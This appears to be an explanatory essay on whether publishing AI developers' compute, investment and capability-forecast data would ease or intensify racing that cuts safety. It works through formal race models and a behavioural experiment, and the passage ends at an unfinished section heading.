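# Public monitoring of AI compute investment and capability forecasts

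## What AI developers do not know about each other, and what could be published

Public monitoring of AI development means collecting and publishing figures on the computing power, money and abilities of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Supporters hope that companies will feel less pressure to hurry, and will spend more on safety, if they know more about one another. Critics worry that the figures will make companies hurry more by showing them how close they are to their competitors or to the goal. Formal models of technology races support both views, depending on what the competitors learn.

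A company that has just finished training a model could release it now or spend three months testing it for dangerous behaviour, and it does not know how close its rivals are. If the nearest is a year behind, the delay costs some revenue. If a rival is three weeks from releasing something comparable, the company may lose customers and its lead, and the public gets a less tested model from the rival anyway. As a rough rule, the company waits if *p* × *L* is smaller than *B*, where *p* is the unknown chance that a rival overtakes it during the three months, *L* is the loss from being overtaken, and *B* is what the testing is worth to the company. With *L* at 10 and *B* at 4, it waits as long as *p* is below 0.4.

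Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its main justification was that if it slowed down while others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that he saw little sense in "unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The person who led the rewriting concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily take the old text for a promise to pause whatever others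 did. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Good evidence that rivals would also stop might have changed Kaplan's mind, but better data on their speed would hardly have done so, because he already took it as known that they were moving fast.

### Terms and scale

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run and research AI models. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications, or more crudely in chips or in the megawatts of electricity a data centre draws. Capital expenditure (capex) is a company's spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and their chips. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Racing means giving up safety for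 speed because a rival might otherwise be first. A company that builds fast only because customers want the product is not racing in this sense.

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as measurement kept up over time. Monitors of AI developers can use public sources or reports that developers must file. Disclosure is the separate step of making the data available, either to everyone or to a named recipient such as a regulator. A capability forecast is a dated or probabilistic statement about what AI systems will be able to do. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information, so better accuracy does not remove it.

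Published counts of capex are inconsistent, even though it is the best-documented quantity in this subject and listed companies report it every quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies' own forecasts for the whole of 2026 add up to $720–740 billion. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026), which also includes Oracle, puts the quarter's total at $230 billion, up 118 per cent, and the five companies' spending over nine months at 2.3 per cent of US gross domestic product. These growth rates imply that four companies spent about $114 billion a year earlier but that five spent only about $106 billion, so the two counts must define capex differently. Fitzgerald, for example, includes Amazon's finance leases.

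### Four things a developer does not know

An AI developer knows only roughly what chips, money and models its competitors have. Capital expenditure gives a partial view of a company's resources and is easy to misread. Microsoft's capital expenditure for the quarter was $45.2 billion, less than analysts had predicted. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief attributed the shortfall to late deliveries of outside capacity and said that demand still exceeded supply. A competitor would therefore have been wrong to read the low figure as waning ambition. Capability is even harder to see because companies use models internally before they release them.

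AI developers are unsure how hard and how near the next capabilities are, even in their own work. A developer could know exactly how many chips a rival has and still not know whether they are enough for, say, a system that does AI research by itself.

AI developers do not know how careful their rivals are about safety. Two companies with equal compute may devote very different shares of it to safety, and a company that promises three months of testing may do only three weeks. Rivals' care matters almost as much as their capabilities to a company deciding whether to wait, because a rival that also stops to test will progress more slowly.

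No competitor knows how dangerous the technology is, so modellers usually have to assume a number. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries competing to build superintelligence, assumes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing and none from a complete pause.

In the rule for the three-month delay, the first three of these affect *p*, and the danger affects *B*, the value of testing. The kinds of information that someone could publish are more relevant to some of these factors than to others.

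| What is published | Rivals' strength | Nearness of next capabilities | Rivals' care | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and investment data | Resources directly, capability by inference | A little, as an input to forecasts | Only if safety work has its own line | No |
| Capability measurements | Directly, for the models tested | Through the trend | No | Partly, if the test is of a dangerous ability |
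| Capability forecasts | Hardly | Directly, if the forecasts are any good | No | Partly: when, more than how bad |
| Safety reports | As a by-product | Hardly | Directly, if outsiders can check them | For the model reported on |

Compute is a weak guide to capability because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of its own pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, after the figures were published, an employee of METR, which measures what AI models can do, said in a personal capacity that this measure is more useful than compute alone, since much of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from efficiency. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*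 (2026), which quotes the remark, adds that the measure leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, and that differences in training data and in how models split up text make scores hard to compare between companies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no equivalent figures from other laboratories are available yet, and that frontier laboratories normally guard such data as trade secrets.

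The table has the least information about how careful rivals are. Only safety reports cover this properly, and readers have to trust the companies that wrote them. Yet when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, it cited rivals' conduct more than their resources.

### The argument for publishing, and the argument against

The hopeful argument needs five things to happen in order.

1. The published data are accurate.
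2. Competitors believe them.
3. Competitors' estimates of one another converge on the truth.
4. Each developer's fear of being overtaken falls.
5. Each developer spends more time and money on safety.

The opposing argument starts from the same place.

1. The published data are accurate.
2. Competitors believe them.
3. Their estimates converge, and the truth turns out to be that a rival is close, or that a valuable capability is within reach.
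4. Fear of being overtaken rises, or the leader sees that one more push will win.
5. Developers take time and money away from safety.

More accurate data therefore strengthen both arguments equally. The hopeful argument also has five steps, more than a one-sentence summary suggests. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier steps held, the chance that all five held would be about one in three.

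Competitors may not believe what a company publishes, because companies have reasons to publish that have little to do with informing anyone. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists several, including signalling strength and commitment to the race and inducing cautious competitors to drop out. A disclosure is easier to believe when it puts the company at a disadvantage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the log-perplexity figures in the post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he acknowledges that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". He judged that shared safety measures justified this. But the figures also advertise a company that is doing well, and a sceptical competitor cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

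Some experimental evidence supports the idea that fear of falling behind makes developers less careful about safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, for at least five rounds and then with a one-in-five chance of the game ending after each further round. Falling behind led players to choose unsafe development, although choosing between two fixed actions in a game is very different from setting a company's budget. The result also complicates the case for publishing accurate data. Such data would reassure a developer that wrongly thought it was behind, but could make another less careful by showing that it really is behind.

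The effect of published estimates on safety depends largely on how close they show competitors to be. In the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut safety drastically. An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman is more pessimistic. As the EA Forum summarises it, moving from no information about capabilities to either private or public information raises the risk. According to the same summary, teams who learn of this result may adopt secrecy as a safety measure and so lose the chance to build trust.

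What developers do at present, while they are still guessing, matters too. In the three-month case a company that guesses *p* at 0.6 releases at once. If data then show that no rival is near, it switches to testing, and if they show a rival close by, it does what it would have done anyway. A company that guesses *p* at 0.3 tests first, and data on its rivals can only push it towards release. Publication should therefore do most good where developers already race out of exaggerated fear, and most harm where they are careful because they underestimate the competition. (This leaves out how the rival responds to the same data, which the formal race models include.)

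Making it clearer how hard superintelligence is to build has its own risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests that uncertainty about the requirements could discourage a race, because neither side can be certain of winning. If the requirements are known, a confident front-runner can work out that it will win and may decide to race. A good forecast could therefore make a race more likely even if it contained nothing about any particular company.

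Most of this assumes that rivals see the data. The hopeful argument depends on what competitors believe, so it does not apply to figures that only a regulator sees. Those figures might still help by informing governments. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to track, among much else, the shares of talent, computing resources and data that different actors control. They predicted that without such monitoring, new systems would keep surprising policymakers, who would respond with hurried and badly informed laws. But they proposed to study what an ordinary customer could buy, without privileged access to companies' internal information. That leaves out unreleased models, which a worried competitor most wants to know about.

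### Rivalry without uncertainty

Two developers who know everything about each other may still race, because releasing data doesn't change how much each would lose by being overtaken. In the rule for the three-month delay, this loss, *L*, comes from the market or from the hostility between the competitors.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms advancing a technology. Each can stop permanently at any time, and each sees immediately when the other stops. Going further raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits for ever. A firm's decision depends on how fast its profits would grow compared with the rate of disaster risk. Suppose another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 2 per cent and carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The firm continues even if its rival has already stopped. This is a competition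 problem, and learning more about the rival would not change the firm's decision. If the monthly chance of disaster is 3 per cent instead, the firm would like to stop provided that its rival stops too. This is a coordination problem, so what each firm can see of the other matters a great deal.

The heads of two frontier developers have described themselves as in the second situation. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he said "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men. Neither gave anything up by answering this way, and neither had to act on his answer.

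By September 2026 the debate had moved from stopping frontier AI development to pacing it, which means deliberately limiting its speed, usually by agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when two profit-seeking firms would pace themselves voluntarily. Each firm chooses a speed between zero and one at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate between those limits. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety, and becomes more likely as the gap grows. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Both firms can observe all of this. Even so, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so two firms with identical and complete data could end up in either, depending on what each expects the other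 to do. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

The firms in that model know how large the risk is, whereas real developers do not know and disagree about it. If the model is roughly right, evidence about the danger could do more to end a race than evidence about rivals' chips, because the size of the danger determines whether restraint is in a firm's own interest at all. Information about rivals still matters. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until deployment, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

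Faster information about rivals does not always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* also considers firms that learn of a rival's stop only after a delay and suspect that the rival may be the kind that never stops. When news is very slow, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. If firms trust each other moderately, speeding up the news can make matters worse before it makes them better. A firm that will soon hear of its rival's stop has good reason to wait for the rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops. Detection has to become faster still before both firms would again choose to stop immediately.

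## How knowing a rival's capability changes the choice of safety

A developer that learns how capable its rival is may take more or less care, depending on what it learns and how much luck the race involves. Much of the later work on this question starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The model is simple enough to solve by hand, so it is easy to see which assumption produces which result.

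### A race that the highest score always wins

In one model, several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Once a team wins, the risk of disaster depends only on its own safety level. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

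The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that skips all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 10, differences in capability usually outweigh that gain. If µ is 0.1, a team without precautions beats any fully careful team, however capable.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that when *e* is 0.4, a team regards a rival's victory as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. The paper notes that a payoff of 0 for everyone makes a disaster equally bad for all teams, which might be true of companies if an accident led to a ban on the technology.

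Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The version below has two teams.

Suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both then choose the same *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. It also takes an extra risk of ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(2*e*), capped at 1.

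Now suppose that each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's. More capable teams still end up with higher scores, so a team wins with probability *x*/µ, and lowering safety by ε reduces its expected payoff by ε*x*/µ. The gain is again *se* times the increase in its chance of winning, which is ε/(µ(1 − *s*′)), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. (If more capable teams use much of their extra capability on safety, scores are closer together and a small cut in safety overtakes more possible rivals.) The loss and gain are equal when *se* = *x*(1 − *s*′), and the solution is *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*). The least capable teams therefore take the most risk, because they seldom win and so the extra danger seldom harms them.

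If both capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the teams matters. The weaker team can win only by setting its safety below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. That would give it a payoff of at most *s* − Δ, whereas letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader chooses Δ/*e*, the highest safety level at which its rival will not challenge it, or 1 if the gap is larger than *e*.

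Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the risk of disaster.

| Information | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster with two teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | µ/(2*e*) | 1 − µ/(2*e*) if µ < 2*e*, otherwise 0 |
| Private | *x*/(1 + *e*) | 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + *e*)) if µ < 1 + *e*, otherwise (1 + *e*)²/(3µ²) |
| Public | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(3*e*) if µ < *e*, otherwise *e*/µ − *e*²/(3µ²) |

Some worked values follow. The last row uses the general formulas that Armstrong and colleagues give for any number of teams.

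| Teams | µ | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.778 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.672 |

With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the risk of disaster is zero under ignorance, about 33 per cent under private knowledge, and 42 per cent under public knowledge. With both at 0.5, all three risks are higher, but public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

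The ranking flips because under private information the winner takes risks when it is weak, while under public information it takes them when its rival is close. On average, the better of two teams has a capability of two-thirds of µ and leads by one-third of µ. Putting these averages into the safety formulas gives 2µ/(3(1 + *e*)) for private information and µ/(3*e*) for public. The public figure is never lower, because *e* is at most 1. If safety had no upper limit, making capabilities public would therefore never raise the risk in this model.

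But no team can be more than completely safe. Without that limit, average safety with µ = 2 and *e* = 1 would be 0.667 under both public and private information. A leader with a gap of 1.5 needs a gap of only 1 to be completely safe, and the surplus can't offset the low safety of a leader whose gap is 0.1. Average safety under public information therefore drops to 0.583. With µ and *e* both at 0.5, the gap never exceeds *e*, so no leader has a surplus, and safety averages 0.333 under public information and 0.222 under private information.

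The difference grows as capability becomes more important. With private information, the winner takes risks only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/µ². With public information, a close rival is enough to make the winner take risks, and the chance of having one falls only as 1/µ. At µ = 10 and *e* = 1, the risks are 1.3 per cent with private information and 9.7 per cent with public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and secrecy when capability matters a lot or enmity is high.

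Complete ignorance sounds like an odd thing to recommend, since a company can test its own models. Armstrong and colleagues reply that AI developers know their resources but not how hard AI is to build, so they are in effect ignorant of their own capability. That was a better description of 2013 than of a company with a nearly finished model on its servers. For such a company, publishing data about rivals replaces private information with public information, and the comparison between those two columns is the one to look at. (Forecasts of how hard the next step is could also tell a developer more about its own position.)

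### How much depends on enmity, truth and the number of rivals

With µ at 2, public information is the riskier kind only if enmity (*e*) exceeds about 0.29. Below that, a leader needs only a small gap to be completely safe. The result therefore depends on how far the race is winner-takes-all. Enmity is low if the runner-up in a commercial race still sells its product and keeps most of its value, and the formulas then favour publication. Publication looks worse if both sides believe that the winner will dominate the world, because enmity is then high.

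In the model, the teams also know each other's enmity exactly, which real developers don't. Suppose the gap is 0.4 and true enmity is 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.8. If it believes its rival's enmity is 1, it will choose 0.4 and triple the risk of disaster from 0.2 to 0.6. Underestimating enmity can be worse. If the true value is 1 and the leader assumes 0.8, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. A rival that foresees this can win with a safety level just under 0.1. Figures on compute or benchmark scores would not correct either mistake.

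In the model, the information is also true and the teams believe it. In practice, a leader would like its rival to overestimate the gap. With *e* at 1 and a true gap of 0.2, a leader whose rival believes the gap is 0.6 can raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.6 without provoking a challenge. If the bluff works, it makes the race safer. But every leader has this reason to exaggerate, so a sensible rival will discount such claims and may decide to hurry. Soviet exaggerations about missiles in the 1950s had roughly that effect on the United States. Public information in the model therefore means figures that a rival can check or otherwise has reason to trust.

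The number of teams has a much larger effect on risk than the step from private to public information. Going from two teams to five, with µ at 2 and enmity at 1, raises the risk under public information from 0.417 to 0.672. With five teams, the difference between private and public information almost disappears. Cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 in the two-team race lowers the private risk to 0.188 and the public risk to 0.229. If these numbers are taken literally, mergers and better relations between rivals deserve more effort than decisions about who sees whose data.

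### When the better team can still lose

An obvious objection is that the whole result depends on the sudden jump in reward at the finish. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lead of 0.001 wins everything. A team that knows it is 0.001 behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory by cutting safety slightly, and its rival knows this and responds. For a team that does not know where it stands, a small cut in safety only slightly improves its chance of winning. Luck smooths out the jump just as ignorance does, so if a real race involves much luck, telling the teams where they stand should do less damage.

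In a peer-reviewed article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model. Two countries race for a powerful military technology. Their capabilities again lie between 0 and µ, and each country's performance is again its capability minus its safety, but the better performer is now only more likely to win. A country whose performance leads by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), a logistic contest function in which *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

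A country with a lead of 0.1 wins with probability 0.525 at *m* = 1, 0.646 at *m* = 6 and 0.953 at *m* = 30. From a tie, a country can gain that lead by accepting ten percentage points more risk of disaster. Suppose that both countries start out completely safe and enmity is 0.9, so each has an expected payoff of 0.55. Taking the extra risk lowers a country's expected payoff to 0.52 at *m* = 1, but raises it to 0.62 at *m* = 6 and 0.86 at *m* = 30.

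The other country faces the same temptation. If the two are equal and know it, in equilibrium both choose a safety level of *s* = 2/(*me*), up to the maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, this gives complete safety at *m* = 1, a safety level of 0.37 at *m* = 6 and only 0.07 at *m* = 30. A known gap helps the leader. At *m* = 6 with a gap of 0.5, the equilibrium safety levels are about 0.63 for the leader and 0.29 for the laggard, and the leader wins 72 per cent of the time. The laggard is somewhat less careful than it would be if the two were equal, but its carelessness matters less because it usually loses.

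Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness (*m*) when information is private and when nobody has any information, unless the risk is already zero. For public information, they prove only that a completely decisive race is riskier than one decided by a coin toss, but in their simulations risk also rises steeply with *m*, then declines slightly once *m* passes about 20. They also prove that having no information is never riskier than having private information. Whether public information is safer than private information depends on *m*. In their plotted example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer up to about *m* = 6 and riskier above that.

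The direction of that switch makes sense. When two countries know they are nearly tied, the value of cutting corners depends heavily on how decisive the race is, so both become much more careful as *m* falls. A country that knows only its own strength has to consider the whole range of rivals it might face. Few of those are exactly level with it, so a change in *m* affects its choice less.

In the article's plotted example, with enmity (*e*) at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public and private information are almost equally risky when the race is infinitely decisive. The risk is 0.4948 with public information and 0.4947 with private, both much worse than the 0.2 with no information. The article prints a condition under which public information is the riskier kind in such a race: µ must exceed ((*e* + 1)³ + *e*²)/(3*e*). The cube appears to be a misprint. At this enmity the printed condition would require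 µ to exceed 2.84, which does not fit the graph. The formulas for two teams in the first table give a square instead, ((*e* + 1)² + *e*²)/(3*e*), but even that condition holds only where µ is at least 1 + *e*. The plotted µ is lower, so the private risk above comes from the other branch of the private formula.

Nobody has measured decisiveness, *m*, for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low while a field is new and to rise as it becomes clear how research effort turns into success. They treat growing confidence among experts as a sign of this rise, as with the atomic bomb between 1939 and 1942. On this view, publishing capabilities does good early on and may do harm near the end, when developers and governments will most want the figures. A convincing forecast could itself raise the decisiveness that competitors perceive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses the same logistic function,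 with a measure of technological uncertainty that equals 1/*m*.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager offer some real-world support for their model in a plain-language summary of their work. They write that leading AI laboratories regularly publish their results and still invest a good deal in safety, which a model with a certain winner would not predict. This evidence is weak because laboratories have since become more guarded about what they publish, and they may invest in safety for reasons unrelated to the race. The three researchers also warn against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

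### Dangerous losers and careless rivals

In both models so far, a losing team does no harm. This is implausible for AI companies, since the second-best company usually releases its model too. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety depend partly on the loser's precautions. Each country then bears all of the lost speed from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so both take fewer precautions. If neither country knows its own or its rival's capability and the race is completely decisive, giving the winner's and loser's precautions equal weight lowers the safety level in the plotted example from 0.8 to 0.44. In simulations with public information, risk also rises as the loser's precautions count for more.

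A related extension lets countries differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. Safety rises or stays the same as the racers' average estimate of the harm increases. But a country that is very concerned about disaster is less careful when racing a careless rival than when racing one like itself. A developer could react similarly to news about a competitor's safety practices, even if the competitor's capability had not changed. Publishing evidence that a developer is careful might therefore reassure its rivals, while evidence that it is careless might make them less careful too.

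### Racing when it is possible to wait

In the models above, each side moves only once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions in response to the others, but in these models no team can pause to observe its rival before deciding. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh point out that questions of what rivals can observe and how they coordinate over time do not arise in a race of this kind.

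*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two countries that can each deploy a technology now or wait. Each country's technical knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. Both countries see both levels. A country that deploys also chooses which version to use. Its most powerful version is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster. A country at level 2 can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better, and at level 3 the technology is completely safe. A disaster lowers each country's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a country's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1.

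If two countries are tied at level 2 and both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is *e*/2, where *e* is enmity. Deploying the weaker version early has some probability *q* of ending the race, whether in victory or disaster, and a smaller probability *r* of disaster. Early deployment is worthwhile only if *q* × *e*/2 is greater than *r*. If *r* is 1 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent, for example, both countries will wait as long as enmity is no higher than 0.2, so being tied does no harm up to that point.

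A country one level behind its rival can deploy only its most powerful version of the technology, which it understands poorly. If enmity is moderate, or if that version has little chance of winning, the laggard holds back, and the race is safer than if the two were level. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is reasonably effective, it takes the risk and deploys. The leader may then deploy earlier too, partly to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. Catching up would make such a laggard more careful, because it could then get the same performance at less risk. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who accepts defeat when far behind but may see cheating as the only hope when a little closer.

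In the race with one move, a known gap always reassures the leader and lets it take more care. Here the same gap can be the most dangerous position, because countries can wait, and tied countries have a fair chance of winning safely later while a laggard does not. Publishing a ranking of developers could therefore reduce risk-taking by those with no hope of winning but increase it among those who are behind and still capable. Stafford and colleagues report similar results with three countries, with disasters that hurt only the country responsible, and without a perfectly safe final level. Their figures describe the equilibrium with the least risk in each situation, so real competitors who coordinate badly could face more risk.

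They also find that news about safety can backfire, because making the technology a little safer can lead countries to deploy versions they would otherwise have held back, and so increase the overall risk. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both countries always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard holds off, and above 20 per cent even tied countries choose the weaker version. Once the countries are already deploying their most powerful version at every stage, further safety improvements reduce the risk.

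Fudenberg and Koh give a more hopeful account of close races in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. This does no harm in itself, because only the leading firm's capability determines the danger. The leader runs ahead of safety research by a chosen distance, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Firms that are level pause together, unless they are already too far beyond what safety research can handle. Each can start racing again if the other breaks away, which helps deter both from doing so, but this works only if each can see the other's position. In a one-move race, seeing a close rival only adds to the pressure, because neither firm can respond later to the other's restraint.

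### What people did when they fell behind

Models differ in how they expect competitors to respond to falling behind. Fudenberg and Koh cite some research on patent races which finds that these competitors become discouraged, while Stafford and colleagues expect some to give up and others to gamble. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han put people in this position in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

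The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. If both players chose safe development, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the treatment. Players could see both sides' past choices, earnings, risk and progress throughout.

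The experiment supported neither preregistered hypothesis. The share of unsafe choices was 56 per cent in both the 60 and the 90 per cent treatments, with a negligible standardised difference of 0.03 between them. Players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. In the 10 per cent treatment, which the experimenters added later, 64 per cent of choices were unsafe, a small to moderate difference of about 0.3 standard deviations from each of the other treatments.

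The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to move an even chance to about 57 per cent. The effect is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates suggest a slight tendency to make more unsafe choices when ahead. A simpler analysis, which assumes that race position affects all players equally, shows no significant effect of position.

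The rival's previous move predicted unsafe choices better than losing the lead did. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times higher after the rival had chosen unsafely, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into 65 per cent (*p* = 0.002). This does not establish cause and effect, because earlier rounds influence both players' later choices. The effect also narrowly misses significance in the mixed-effects analysis that the experimenters had planned beforehand (*p* = 0.057). Still, the data give more support to the idea that players copy a careless rival than to the idea that they panic when they lose the lead. Monitoring could therefore be more useful for showing what a rival is doing about safety than for showing its place in the ranking.

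The players who fell behind did not give up, but they had little reason to. They could not leave the race or save money by trying less, and unsafe development always paid more in the current round. Setbacks affected only winners and tied players, so someone too far behind to win could choose unsafe development at no risk. In the theoretical models, by contrast, a disaster hurts everyone, so even a player who is far behind has a reason to avoid unsafe development.

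The experiment also had no treatment that hid the rival's position, so it cannot show whether people race less when they know more about each other, or whether reassuring news slows them down as much as alarming news speeds them up. A version in which some pairs see each other's progress and others have to guess would test the models' central claim directly. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency and monitoring among the extensions they would like to see.

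## How forecasts of progress affect racing and safety spending

Developers may respond to a capability forecast even if it doesn't predict who will get there first, as is usually the case. They have more reason to hurry when the path to a valuable capability looks certain, or when the capability looks near rather than distant. The expected date also affects whether safety research that takes years is worth starting.

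### The value of waiting

A company considering an irreversible investment often gains by waiting, because it can still invest if the news is good and keep its money if the news is bad. In the 1980s, economists worked out how much waiting is worth to a single firm. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models two firms facing this choice. Each can pay a fixed cost to start research aimed at the same patent, whose value rises and falls unpredictably. Once a firm has started, discovery comes at random, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole patent.

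A firm with no rival should wait to start a project until its expected value is β/(β − 1) times its cost, where β depends on the interest rate and on the expected growth and volatility (σ) of the patent's value. With an interest rate of 5 per cent and no expected growth, β is ½(1 + √(1 + 0.4/σ²)). The firm then waits until the expected value is 1.4 times the cost at a yearly volatility of 10 per cent, 1.9 times at 20 per cent and 3.3 times at 40 per cent. A trusted forecast that reduced the remaining uncertainty would lower this multiple, so the firm would start sooner even if its estimate of the project's value had not changed.

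Competition reduces the value of waiting. If starting first meant winning at once, each firm would want to start just before the other, and both would be ready to start as soon as the project broke even. In Weeds's model, a firm that starts first gets only a head start, since the other may still make the discovery. One firm may start early and the other follow, or both may wait even longer than a lone firm would, because each knows that starting would prompt the other to start. This joint delay requires enough uncertainty, so a forecast that removed the uncertainty might also end the delay.

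In that model, a failed project costs a firm only its own investment. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a disaster that hurts all competitors equally, and applies the result to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all important tasks. In a simplified version, AGI works safely with probability 0.8 and otherwise causes a disaster in which each side loses *D*. Deployment costs 1, and if AGI works safely, the first side to deploy it gains 10 and the other gains nothing. The side that deploys expects 7 − 0.2*D*, and the side that lets its rival deploy expects −0.2*D*, so going first is better by 7, however large *D* is. With *D* at 100, the two sides expect −13 and −20, so both want to go first, although both would get 0 if nobody deployed. Tan calls the conditions that produce this outcome the "suicide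 region" and finds that this region grows as *D* increases.

If that is right, even a convincing forecast of disaster would not slow anyone down. But the result depends on each side believing that the other will deploy anyway, an assumption Tan defends for a race already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that choose at the same time between a normal and an accelerated programme. They find that when the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of being first, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. A forecast of danger could therefore restrain developers who still think their rivals might hold back, but have little effect on the rest. Tan instead proposes changing the payoffs, by making developers liable for unsafe deployment or having the winner share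 the prize.

### When the outcome becomes predictable

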